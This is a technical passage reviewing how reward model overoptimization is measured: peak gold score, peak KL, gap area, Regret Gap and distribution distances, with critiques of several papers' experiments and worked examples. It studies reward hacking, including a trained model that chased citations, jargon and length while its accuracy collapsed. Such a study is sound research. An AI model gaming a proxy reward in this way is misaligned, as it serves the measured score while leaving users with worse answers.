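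Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that achieves a gain of this order. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes roughly M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then draws about e^K of these answers at random and picks the highest-ranked one. When data are the limiting factor, the gain is about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M. With noisy comparisons, the gain is of the same order but takes more data to reach.

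The theory explains how high the gold reward can go, but not why it falls afterwards. It assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. For any policy, the mean proxy reward equals the mean gold reward on average, so the two curves coincide. A larger KL budget cannot reduce the achievable gain. Real gold curves decline because trained reward models differ from this ideal proxy.

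### The experiment

To test the prediction, the team drew 1,000 training prompts from conversations on a public chatbot comparison site. An open 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. The team then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the same Qwen3 family, training each size on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 pairs.

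For the evaluation, the same policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The team ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest mean gold gain for each proxy. They then fitted straight lines to these peaks against √log M and three other functions of M.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but hardly distinguish √log M from log M.

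In another version, the team drew the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in gold reward. About a third of the labels (33.6%) differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest proxy, log M now fitted slightly better than √log M, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted slightly better. With noisy labels and 1.7 billion parameters, for example, its R² was 0.963, against 0.957 for log M.

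The team also replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It gives every answer in the pool a probability proportional to an exponential function of its proxy reward. The results were almost the same. For the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, √log M had an R² of 0.970, compared with 0.972 for best-of-n.

The choice between √log M and log M matters for extrapolation. Suppose a developer wants to raise the peak again by as much as it rose when the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This takes 500 times as much data, or 150 million comparisons, if the peak grows with log M, and about 1.2 billion comparisons if it grows with √log M.

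### How far the experiment supports the theory

Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the amount of data, from two in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, which the theory does not include. A reward model may learn much less from 300 comparisons on each of two prompts than from one comparison on each of 600 prompts.

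In the theory, a comparison also gives no information about answers outside the pair, even similar ones. But all the evaluation prompts in the experiment were new, so the proxies could raise the gold reward only by applying patterns they had learned from other answers. The agreement in shape is interesting, but the experiment does not test the mechanism in the proof.

It also doesn't test the constants. At 8 nats, the KL limit is about 4σ. If every compared answer is always available to the policy, the upper bound from the data exceeds this limit once M is above about 1,500. Taken literally, the two bounds would allow the peak to stop growing there, but the measured peaks kept growing with more data. The proxies evidently learned much less from their comparisons than the data bound permits.

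The gold rewards were not exactly normal either. For four prompts that the team examined, the distributions had a longer tail on the low side, so very good answers were rarer than a normal distribution would predict. The peak's slow growth does not seem to require exact normality.

The grid ends at n = 8,192. If the gold reward is still rising there, the recorded peak is only a lower bound on the true one. The team's scaling plots label each peak with the number of comparisons but not the n at which it occurred, so they do not show which peaks, if any, lay at the edge. The risk is greatest for proxies trained on the most data, because their gold curves tend to turn down latest. Underestimating only those peaks would make the growth appear to slow, which would favor √log M over log M.

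The score at the largest n is also based on the least data. A pool of 8,192 answers contains only one group of 8,192, so the last point uses a single answer per prompt, or 128 answers altogether. At n = 4,096, the top-ranked answer still has half the weight. Any end score measured at the full size of the pool likewise depends on one answer per prompt.

Finally, the team chose the n with the highest mean gain on the same 128 prompts it used to compute the reported score. This makes the peaks somewhat too high on average, although the fitted shape will change little if the bias is similar for all amounts of data. A developer who wants to estimate the gain in practice should choose n on one set of prompts and measure the gain on another.

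### When are two peaks comparable?

The peak gold score uses only gold rewards, so rescaling the proxy does not change it under best-of-n. Rescaling the gold reward changes the peak, the end score and the drop by the same factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the gold rewards helps only if everyone computes it the same way. As Fan and colleagues note, comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. This constant cancels out of the gain, because the initial and optimized policies answer the same prompts, but not out of a standard deviation computed over answers to different prompts. Two gold models with identical preferences could therefore give different peak gold scores. Computing the standard deviation within each prompt avoids this problem.

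Scores are comparable only if the initial policy is also the same. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak, so the same reward model would score lower with the larger policy. When the gold standard is accuracy, a policy that already answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points.

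The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the sampled answers were correct. This makes differences between reward models easier to see, because selection can do little when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. But the gain on the remaining prompts will usually be larger than on the full benchmark.

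## How precisely can the KL at the peak be located?

The peak KL is the distance at which the gold curve is highest. It is appealing because it directly measures how far developers can safely optimize against a reward model, which Gao and colleagues wanted to predict. It also doesn't depend on the unit of gold reward.

For the same reason, the peak KL does not measure how much a reward model helps. A reward model with α = 0.08 and β = 0.02 peaks at 4 nats, as Model B does, but gains only 0.08 where Model B gains 0.80. A later peak is not necessarily higher, either. Model A peaks at 6.25 nats, but at a lower gold score than Model B.

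### Flat peaks

A smooth curve has zero slope at its highest point, so a short move to either side hardly changes the score. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward at distance d is lower than the peak by exactly

β(d − d*)²

If an experiment cannot detect differences in gold reward smaller than some error ε, the apparent peak may be anywhere within √(ε/β) of the true one. An error of 0.02, or 2% of a standard deviation of gold reward, leaves these ranges:

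| Reward model | True peak KL | Range of d | Range of KL (nats) | Range of n, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.25 | 2.09 to 2.91 | 4.4 to 8.5 | 215 to 12,800 |
| Model B | 4 | 1.68 to 2.32 | 2.8 to 5.4 | 45 to 580 |
| α = 0.08, β = 0.02 | 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 | 6 to 22,000 |

The ranges for Models A and B overlap, although their true peaks are 2.25 nats apart. For the weak reward model in the last row, the experiment gives almost no information about where the peak is. The PPO formula has the same problem. With α = 0.40 and β = 0.20, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 nats, and every point between about 4.1 and 12.2 nats is within 0.02 of the peak value.

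Halving the range takes 16 times as many prompts, because the range shrinks with the square root of the random error in the mean, and that error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The uncertainty in the location depends on the error in the difference between two points on the curve. When the same pool of answers supplies both points, much of the noise cancels, so the location is less uncertain than the error bars on the separate points suggest.

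A flat peak is convenient for a developer who only wants to know when to stop, because the loss is at most 0.02 anywhere in Model B's range. The upper end requires about 13 times as many answers as the lower end, so the developer may as well stop early.

In a simulated training run in *Critical-State RL* (2026), stopping too late lowered the gold reward only slightly. The gold reward in this invented example peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Evaluations have a random error of 0.02, and training stops after four evaluations without improvement. Over 400 seeds, runs stopped on the gold reward ended at step 9.2 on average, with a KL distance of 0.036 and a gold reward of 0.560. Runs stopped on the proxy reward ended at step 19.0 on average, with a KL distance of 0.064 (78% larger) and a gold reward of 0.547 (0.013 lower).

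The same flatness makes the peak KL a poor score for ranking reward models. Two experiments can produce nearly identical gold reward curves and still give very different peak KLs.

### Errors in the fit

Fitting a formula to the whole curve reduces the effect of noise near the top, but the location of the fitted peak is sensitive to the coefficients. Suppose a fit gives the right α but a β that is 10% too low. Under the best-of-n formula, the estimated peak KL is 23% too high, as calculated earlier, but the peak gold score is only 11% too high. Under the PPO formula with a true α/β of 2, the estimated peak KL is 11.5 nats instead of 7.4, which is 56% too high, while the peak gold score is only 12% too high.

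The error grows with α/β. Reducing β by 1% raises the PPO peak KL by about 2α/β percent and the peak height by about α/β − 1 percent. In the earlier example, where α/β = 3 and a 10% reduction in β moved the peak from 55 to 106 nats, the height rises by 26%. The PPO formula therefore locates late peaks least accurately, and the reward models that look most robust are the ones with late peaks.

In practice, a fit usually gets both coefficients wrong. If it underestimates β, it tends to underestimate α too, because the two errors partly cancel over the measured range. This makes a bad fit hard to notice. Suppose a best-of-n experiment on Model B stops at n = 32. A curve with α = 0.76 and β = 0.17 stays within 0.014 of Model B's true curve over that range, but it peaks at 5 nats (n of about 400) instead of 4 nats (n of about 150). The fitted KL at the peak is therefore 25% too high, while the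 fitted peak gold score, 0.85 instead of 0.80, is only about 6% too high.

### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the peak without assuming a formula for the gold curve. The definition applies to any method of choosing among sampled answers that has one adjustable parameter, such as n, where raising the parameter increases both the proxy reward and the KL distance. The hacking threshold is a setting beyond which the mean gold reward is always lower than at the threshold.

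Their printed definition takes the largest setting with this property. But on a curve with a single peak, every setting past the peak also has it. The peak is the smallest such setting, and they use it as the threshold in their equations and experiments.

For best-of-n, let u again be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that an answer beats on proxy reward, and let r(u) be the mean gold reward of answers at that percentile. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the mean gold reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

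∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative when u is below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so a small increase in n moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the peak, the gold reward lost below that percentile equals the gold reward gained above it. For n = 100, it is the 99th percentile. Whether the gold curve is still rising at n = 100 therefore depends heavily on the top 1% of answers, which are few in any sample.

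Khalaf and colleagues solve the equation numerically with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs gold scores for a calibration set but does not need access to the policy's probabilities. In their simplest example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), and the mean gold reward under best-of-n is proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

This is highest at n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 give exactly the same score. The peak is flat here too, since n = 6 and n = 26 both give a gold reward only 12% below the maximum.

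#### Four shapes, and some others

Khalaf and colleagues name four possible shapes of gold curve: monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise and then a fall), "reward grokking" (a fall and then a rise) and immediate decline. Only reward hacking has a peak between the two ends. They predict the shape from the slope of r(u) at the lowest and highest percentiles. For example, they predict reward hacking if gold reward increases with proxy reward among the worst answers but decreases among the best. The slope at the top governs the curve at very large n, but the slope at the bottom is a less reliable guide to how the curve begins, because best-of-n starts at n = 1, where every percentile has equal weight.

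Their theorem that the gold curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward is not true in general. Suppose that answers between the 40th and 60th percentiles of proxy reward have a gold reward of 1, those between the 98th and 99.5th have 0.2, and all others have 0. The mean gold reward under best-of-n is then 0.206 at n = 2, 0.033 at n = 10, 0.095 at n = 100 and 0.016 at n = 500, so the curve has two peaks. The best-of-n gold curve has at most one peak if r(u) rises and falls no more than once.

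The threshold condition also holds at the bottom of a dip, so a developer who solves the equation must check that the solution is a maximum and should ideally compare it with the rest of the curve.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the same four shapes by comparing the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring incorrect one. Accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 if a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, accuracy depends on which group has more extreme proxy rewards.

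Suppose that proxy rewards are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and incorrect answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls. The two maxima are equal at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This turning point only approximates the peak, and it is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.40, n* is about 23. If the 0.40 is underestimated by 10%, as 0.36, the estimate of n* roughly doubles, to about 47.

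#### The experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. The gold score rose and then fell as n increased to 1,000. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5% of summaries, ordinary best-of-n lost a noticeable amount of gold reward. They also tested a softer version that sometimes picks lower-scoring summaries, with its randomness tuned on gold scores. From about n = 50, it achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n.

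The second experiment followed Coste and colleagues' setup. The team trained small proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, using four seeds for each combination. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in gold reward was more pronounced with label noise and with less training data. In some runs, however, it fell from the start, which puts the peak at n = 1 and the peak KL at zero. In others, it fell or stayed level over small and medium n and then rose suddenly at large n.

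Because these proxies share an architecture and a gold standard, the variety in their curves' shapes is a problem for using the peak KL as a general score. The team marks thresholds on the curves but does not estimate their uncertainty, so the experiment does not show how precisely one can locate them.

### When the peak is outside the tested range

An experiment may also stop before the gold curve turns down, as in Yu, Wu and Block's *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They lower the proxy reward of unfamiliar answers. To identify these, they train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. They then run best-of-n with n doubling from 1 to 512.

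With an ordinary reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. With the penalty added, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. For one of the six designs the team tried for the second network, the highest accuracy and the accuracy at n = 512 were both 82.2%.

The peak for this design is at n = 512 or beyond, so the peak KL is at least 5.2 nats. Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that the experiment gives only a lower limit. The true peak might be at n = 600 or n = 60,000, or accuracy might level off and never fall. In two of the other designs, accuracy at n = 512 was only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points below its highest value, a difference too small to establish that accuracy had started to fall.

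Censored peaks bias comparisons if researchers handle them carelessly. Suppose three runs of a training method have true peak KLs of 4, 5 and 9 nats, and every test stops at n = 512. The true mean is 6 nats. Dropping the third run gives a mean of 4.5, and recording its peak as 5.2, the KL at n = 512, gives about 4.7. Both shortcuts penalize the method for its most robust run. They also understate the difference between two methods when one has more late peaks.

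The median is safer because in this example it is 5 nats for any third value above the limit. Researchers can also report the third value as "at least 5.2 nats" and use the methods that medical statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. These methods still require every run to have a peak, and a curve that rises indefinitely has none.

The spacing of the tests creates a milder form of the same problem. Even without noise, if n doubles each time and accuracy is highest at n = 64, the peak of a smooth, single-humped curve lies between n = 32 and n = 128, or between 2.5 and 3.9 nats of KL.

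### Whether a peak appears depends on the task

Yu and colleagues used the same policy and reward model on other tasks, with different results. On harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A peak KL measured on one set of prompts describes the reward model only on those prompts, and an average over many tasks can hide a severe decline on some of them.

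*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with simulated robots. At each decision, a policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results and picked the best one. The main outcome was how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule.

Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, this rate rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. But on the hardest human-safety tasks, when the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, it fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. It still fell, from 77% to 64%, when each task was repeated 18 times instead of 10. With an error-free simulator, the rate stayed above 80%.

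Other groups of tasks had no clear peak. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, the rate on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 56% at n = 5 to 48% at n = 30, then returned to 56% at n = 75. With only 50 runs at each point, this dip may well be due to chance.

These groups were chosen after the results were known, which makes striking declines more likely to appear. In the example that fell from 82% to 70%, the mean predicted reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so the proxy was not simply rising while the true outcome worsened. The robot makes many choices in each run, so the KL formula for a single best-of-n choice does not give the KL distance of the whole run.

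### Stopping without an exact location

During training, a developer can recognize the peak only after passing it. *EvalStop* (2026), a system for managing many training jobs, stops a job after its evaluation score falls k times in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. If the true curve is flat and the evaluation errors are independent, k consecutive falls occur by chance with probability 1/(k + 1)! at any given point, which is 1 in 6 for k = 2 and 1 in 24 for k = 3. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but uses more computation after the peak.

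Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point for each problem without gold scores. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy rewards seen so far and treat the higher one as the correct answers. If the lower distribution is wider, they estimate n* and stop after drawing that many answers, with a minimum of 32.

They tested the rule on a collection with 10,000 answers to each problem. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimization, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined, and it needed fewer answers. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more answers kept helping. A more exact equation for n* changed the accuracy very little, as expected if the peaks are flat.

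A different selection rule can remove the need to find a peak in N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. As N grows, the rule identifies the top 1/M of the distribution more accurately, and the KL distance of the selected answers approaches log M. The paper guarantees that performance then does not deteriorate with N. The developer still has to choose M, which sets the amount of optimization.

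## What does the area between the proxy and gold curves measure?

The normalized gap area, γ, uses both the proxy and gold curves, while the peak gold score, the drop and the peak KL use only the gold curve. Kim and colleagues proposed γ and call it the degree of overoptimization.

To calculate γ, one fits the best-of-n formula x(α − βx) to each curve, with x = d. If f(x) is the fitted gold curve and g(x) is the fitted proxy curve, then

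γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

γ is the area between the curves up to the range limit k, divided by the area under the gold curve. It is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when the area between them equals the area under the gold curve.

### γ in terms of the coefficients

The area under x(α − βx) from 0 to k is

αk²/2 − βk³/3 = k²(3α − 2kβ)/6

When the proxy curve lies above the gold curve over the whole range, the area between them is the difference between two such areas. The factor k²/6 cancels, which leaves

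γ = [3(α_p − α_g) − 2k(β_p − β_g)] / [3α_g − 2kβ_g]

where p stands for proxy and g for gold. If the curves cross within the range, this formula lets the areas on either side of the crossing cancel, so one has to split the integral there.

For Model A at k = 2, the numerator is 0.90 + 0.28 = 1.18 and the denominator is 1.80 − 0.48 = 1.32, so γ is 0.89. Other range limits give:

| k | Largest n, roughly | γ for Model A | γ for Model B |
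|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 1.74 | 2.25 |

A lower γ is supposed to be better, so Model B looks better at k = 2 and Model A looks better at k = 3. The order changes at k = 2.9, or n of about 11,500. When k is very small, only the initial slopes matter, and γ is close to α_p/α_g − 1, which is 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B. As k grows, the β terms matter more, and B's gold curve turns down sooner.

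γ can be positive even if the gold reward never falls. If both values of β were zero, the gold curve would keep rising, but γ would still be α_p/α_g − 1. Ordinary noise in the reward model can therefore produce a large γ without overoptimization.

The denominator reaches zero at k = 3α_g/(2β_g), which is three times d*, the value of d at the gold peak. The fitted gold curve returns to zero at 2d* and is negative after that, and at 3d* the negative area cancels the positive area. γ grows without limit as k approaches 3d* and is negative just beyond it.

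For Models A and B, 3d* is 7.5 and 6, far beyond what best-of-n can reach. But a gold curve that peaks at n = 4 has a d* of about 0.8, so its γ diverges at about n = 1,000. A range limit that works for good reward models can therefore make γ meaningless for bad ones.

Kim and colleagues describe k as the largest KL distance, but they presumably used the largest value of its square root, d, because d is their horizontal axis and their data end there. They sampled up to n = 1,024, where the KL distance is 5.93 nats and d is 2.44. With k = 2.44, γ is 1.02 for Model A and 0.93 for Model B. Setting k = 5.93 would give 4.6 for A and more than 80 for B, because B's γ diverges at k = 6.

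### What do the published values measure?

Nine of the 14 reward models in the study give a whole answer one score. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The policies were two language models, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both generated 1,024 answers to each of the 500 high-school mathematics problems in the MATH500 benchmark, so every reward model scored 512,000 answers per policy.

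The two gold standards were answer correctness and the process reward model with the highest best-of-64 accuracy. The values of γ below are based on correctness.

The printed formula needs proxy and gold scores to be on a common scale, but the appendix describes no step that puts them on one. The process reward models combine step scores between 0 and 1, while most of the others give scores with no fixed range. If a reward model's mean score rose by 5 while accuracy rose by 0.2, both linearly, γ would be 24, but every published value is between 0 and 1.02.

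The values make more sense if both curves show gold reward. Then f would be the gold reward of the answers that the gold standard selects, and g the gold reward of the answers that the proxy selects. The paper does not state this, but its appendix defines the plotted points as the mean gold reward of the answers with the highest proxy reward, which matches g.

The results for individual reward models also fit this interpretation. The weakest one reached an accuracy of only 26.2% with best-of-64 on the Mistral policy, and its γ is 0.994. If its selections are hardly better than random, g is close to zero and γ should be close to 1. With a nearly flat gold curve, the printed formula would divide by a number close to zero and could make γ very large. With the Llama policy, the same reward model has a γ of 1.018, which would mean that its selections were slightly worse than random on average.

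If this is how the team calculated γ, it can be rewritten as

γ = 1 − (gold area with proxy selection) / (gold area with gold selection)

For a given policy and gold standard, the second area is the same for every reward model, so γ ranks reward models by the area under their ordinary gold curves. The proxy's scores matter only for how they order the answers. The best process reward model has a γ of 0.416 with the Mistral policy, so it achieves about 58% of the gain available to a selector that picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

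This selection version of γ can rank models differently from the printed formula. At k = 3, the area under the gold curve is 1.62 for Model A and 1.80 for Model B, so the selection version ranks B above A, the reverse of the printed formula's ranking. Anyone who reports γ should therefore state which rewards the two curves show.

### How well does γ predict performance?

Kim and colleagues compared γ with the accuracy of policies optimized in two ways, best-of-64 and PPO. They tested best-of-64 on MATH500 and on Gaokao-math, a set of 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. They could not run PPO with every reward model, partly because process reward models need solutions with clearly separated steps. The results they list for each reward model give these values of r², the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line in γ explains:

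| Policy | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao-math | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | 0.99 (14 reward models) | 0.89 (14) | 0.75 (10) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.95 (14) | 0.82 (14) | 0.82 (9) |

In all six cases, a higher γ goes with lower accuracy.

The r² of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 uses the same problems, policy, reward model and standard of correctness as γ. If γ is based on the area under the curve of accuracy against d, best-of-64 accuracy is essentially the height of that curve at one point, so the two should agree closely.

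Gaokao-math is a better test because it uses different problems, and PPO is an even better one because it changes the optimizer. But the PPO results for the Mistral policy range only from 26.0% to 30.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 28% is about 2 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the scatter and perhaps some of the ranking.

#### Benchmarks that track γ

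Measuring γ takes a lot of compute, so the team looked for a test that could predict it with less compute. They built 16 benchmarks from correct and incorrect answers to the MATH500 problems and checked how closely the scores on each followed γ.

The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, was one of the worst predictors of γ, with an r² of 0.03 for the Mistral policy. It pairs correct solutions written by humans with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Length may be part of the reason for the weak correlation, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model's preference for short or long answers can therefore raise or lower its score on these pairs.

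The closest match to γ came from a benchmark with three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, drawn from many language models. A reward model got credit for a problem only if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one. Scores under this rule had an r² of 0.94 with γ. Giving partial credit on the same answers, based on the share of the nine correct–incorrect pairs that the reward model ordered correctly, produced an r² of 0.89.

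For PPO accuracy, the order was reversed, with an r² of 0.74 for the all-or-nothing rule and 0.83 for the lenient rule. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a steady learning signal more than a perfect ranking, which would favor the lenient rule. They treat the reversal as a case of Goodhart's law and therefore recommend γ as a tool for checking benchmarks, not as the final goal.

The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. With only ten reward models, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.93, which includes 0.83. The difference for the Llama policy is in the same direction but smaller (0.78 against 0.82). It comes from nine reward models, seven of which also appear in the Mistral results.

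### Why a gap depends on units

The area in the printed formula depends on the proxy's unit. Doubling Model A's proxy scores, which changes none of its best-of-n answers, would raise its γ at k = 2 from 0.89 to 2.79, and halving them would lower it to 0.09. Depending on the unit, A would look much worse or much better than Model B.

A standard scaling method would make the results comparable. One option is to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation. Another is to rescale the proxy to match the gold model's preference probabilities, as Gao and colleagues did.

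The choice matters even in the simplest case. Suppose that proxy and gold rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. If each is in units of its own standard deviation, noise in the proxy makes the gold curve rise at 60% of the proxy's rate, and γ is 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67. Rescaling the proxy to match the gold preferences shrinks its scores, which largely removes this gap and brings γ close to zero.

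*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* defines the proxy gap as the mean proxy reward minus the mean gold reward, and notes that changing the proxy's unit or adding a constant to its scores changes this gap. It suggests also reporting the gap minus the initial policy's gap, to separate an error that was already there from one that optimization made worse.

For example, if 3 were added to all of Model A's proxy scores, the gap would be 3 for the initial policy and 3.88 for best-of-n at d = 2. Subtracting the initial gap leaves 0.88, the distance between the original curves at d = 2. The formula behind γ already requires this subtraction, because both fitted curves must start at zero.

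Subtracting the initial gap removes any constant offset between the proxy and gold rewards, but the result still depends on the units in which reward is measured. The paper therefore advises against comparing gaps from unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and recommends always reporting the proxy and gold rewards separately.

Even in a fixed unit, a wider gap doesn't have to mean a worse policy. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the proxy reward at a given KL distance went up, but the gold reward at that distance did not measurably change. The gap widened even though the answers were about as good as before.

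### The Regret Gap

Another way to deal with units is to estimate the exchange rate between proxy and gold rewards from the start of training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use this approach in a score they call the Regret Gap:

Regret Gap = (proxy gain) − c × (gold gain)

Both gains are smoothed and measured from the start of training. The constant c is the slope from regressing proxy reward on gold reward over the first 10% of training. This relies on the two rewards moving together during this warm-up, so the score stays near zero as long as they keep rising in the same proportion.

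With perfect calibration at the origin, c for a best-of-n curve would be α_p/α_g, and the Regret Gap would be

d²(α_p β_g/α_g − β_p)

At d = 2, this is 0.52 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. The formula excludes a constant difference in slope, which γ includes, and measures only how much more the gold curve bends than the proxy curve. The result is still in proxy units, so doubling the proxy scores doubles it.

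Sahoo and Shenk tested the score by training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which may have cut off the answer at the end. The Regret Gap came close to 2 at times and finished at 1.097.

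The warm-up assumption looks doubtful in this run. Training took 476 steps, so the warm-up covered about the first 48. The team measured accuracy at three points in that period:

| Step | Mean proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The proxy reward was rising while accuracy fell, so the two had apparently diverged before the calibration was complete. If this made c negative, a fall in gold reward would reduce the Regret Gap when it should increase it. The sign of c is uncertain because the paper does not give its value, and the accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, whereas c comes from rewards during training.

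The gold reward in this experiment was also a poor measure of the damage. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model answered 50% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for a mean reward of 0.10. Afterward, it answered about 7% correctly and 4% incorrectly, for a mean of about 0.03. Accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points, but the mean gold reward fell by only about 0.07, so the Regret Gap mostly reflects the rise in the proxy reward. The experiment also used only one model and one seed.

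### Comparing reward distributions

All the gaps above compare averages. Two reward models can give similar rewards on average but different rewards to the best answers, which matter most for optimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards to detect such differences.

They first shift and rescale both sets of rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which solves the problem of units and zero points. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical distance between two distributions. It relies on a similarity function that is 1 for two equal rewards and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

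s(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/(2w²))

where w is a chosen width. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two proxy rewards, plus the average similarity between two gold rewards, minus twice the average similarity between a proxy reward and a gold reward. If the two distributions are identical, these terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

The experiment had four rounds, each with 6,000 steps of PPO and a proxy retrained on comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Every 300 steps, the policy answered 2,000 new instructions, and the proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the answers.

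The gap between the mean proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round when each new proxy was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far and PPO restarted each time from the original policy. Within each round, however, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL distances, most rapidly in the first round. The proxy and gold reward distributions therefore still differed in shape after their means had moved closer together.

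However, the MMD does not depend on which answer received which reward. Suppose the gold model gives three answers rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy gives the same answers 1, 0 and −1. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, although the proxy gives its highest reward to the worst answer. Conversely, replacing every proxy reward r with eʳ changes the shape of the distribution, and therefore the MMD, but best-of-n still selects the same answers.

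The standardization also has a drawback if the team repeats it at every evaluation, because it removes the difference between the mean rewards, which is what an overoptimization curve shows. The MMD would then not change if the proxy reward rose steadily while the gold reward fell, provided the shapes of the distributions stayed the same. Wolf and colleagues plot the MMD next to the two mean rewards, where it adds information that the means lack.

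## Do the scores rank reward models the same way?

The scores described so far can rank the same two reward models in opposite orders. The table lists them for the invented Models A and B. The peak gold score and the peak KL come from the full fitted curves. For scores that depend on the range limit, the table gives values at k = 2 (n of about 150) and k = 3 (n of about 22,000).

| Score | Better if | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
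|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | higher | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| β | lower | 0.12 | 0.20 | A |
| Peak gold score | higher | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| Peak KL (nats) | higher | 6.25 | 4 | A |
| End score, k = 2 | higher | 0.72 | 0.80 | B |
| End score, k = 3 | higher | 0.72 | 0.60 | A |
| Drop, k = 2 | lower | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Drop, k = 3 | lower | 0.03 | 0.20 | A |
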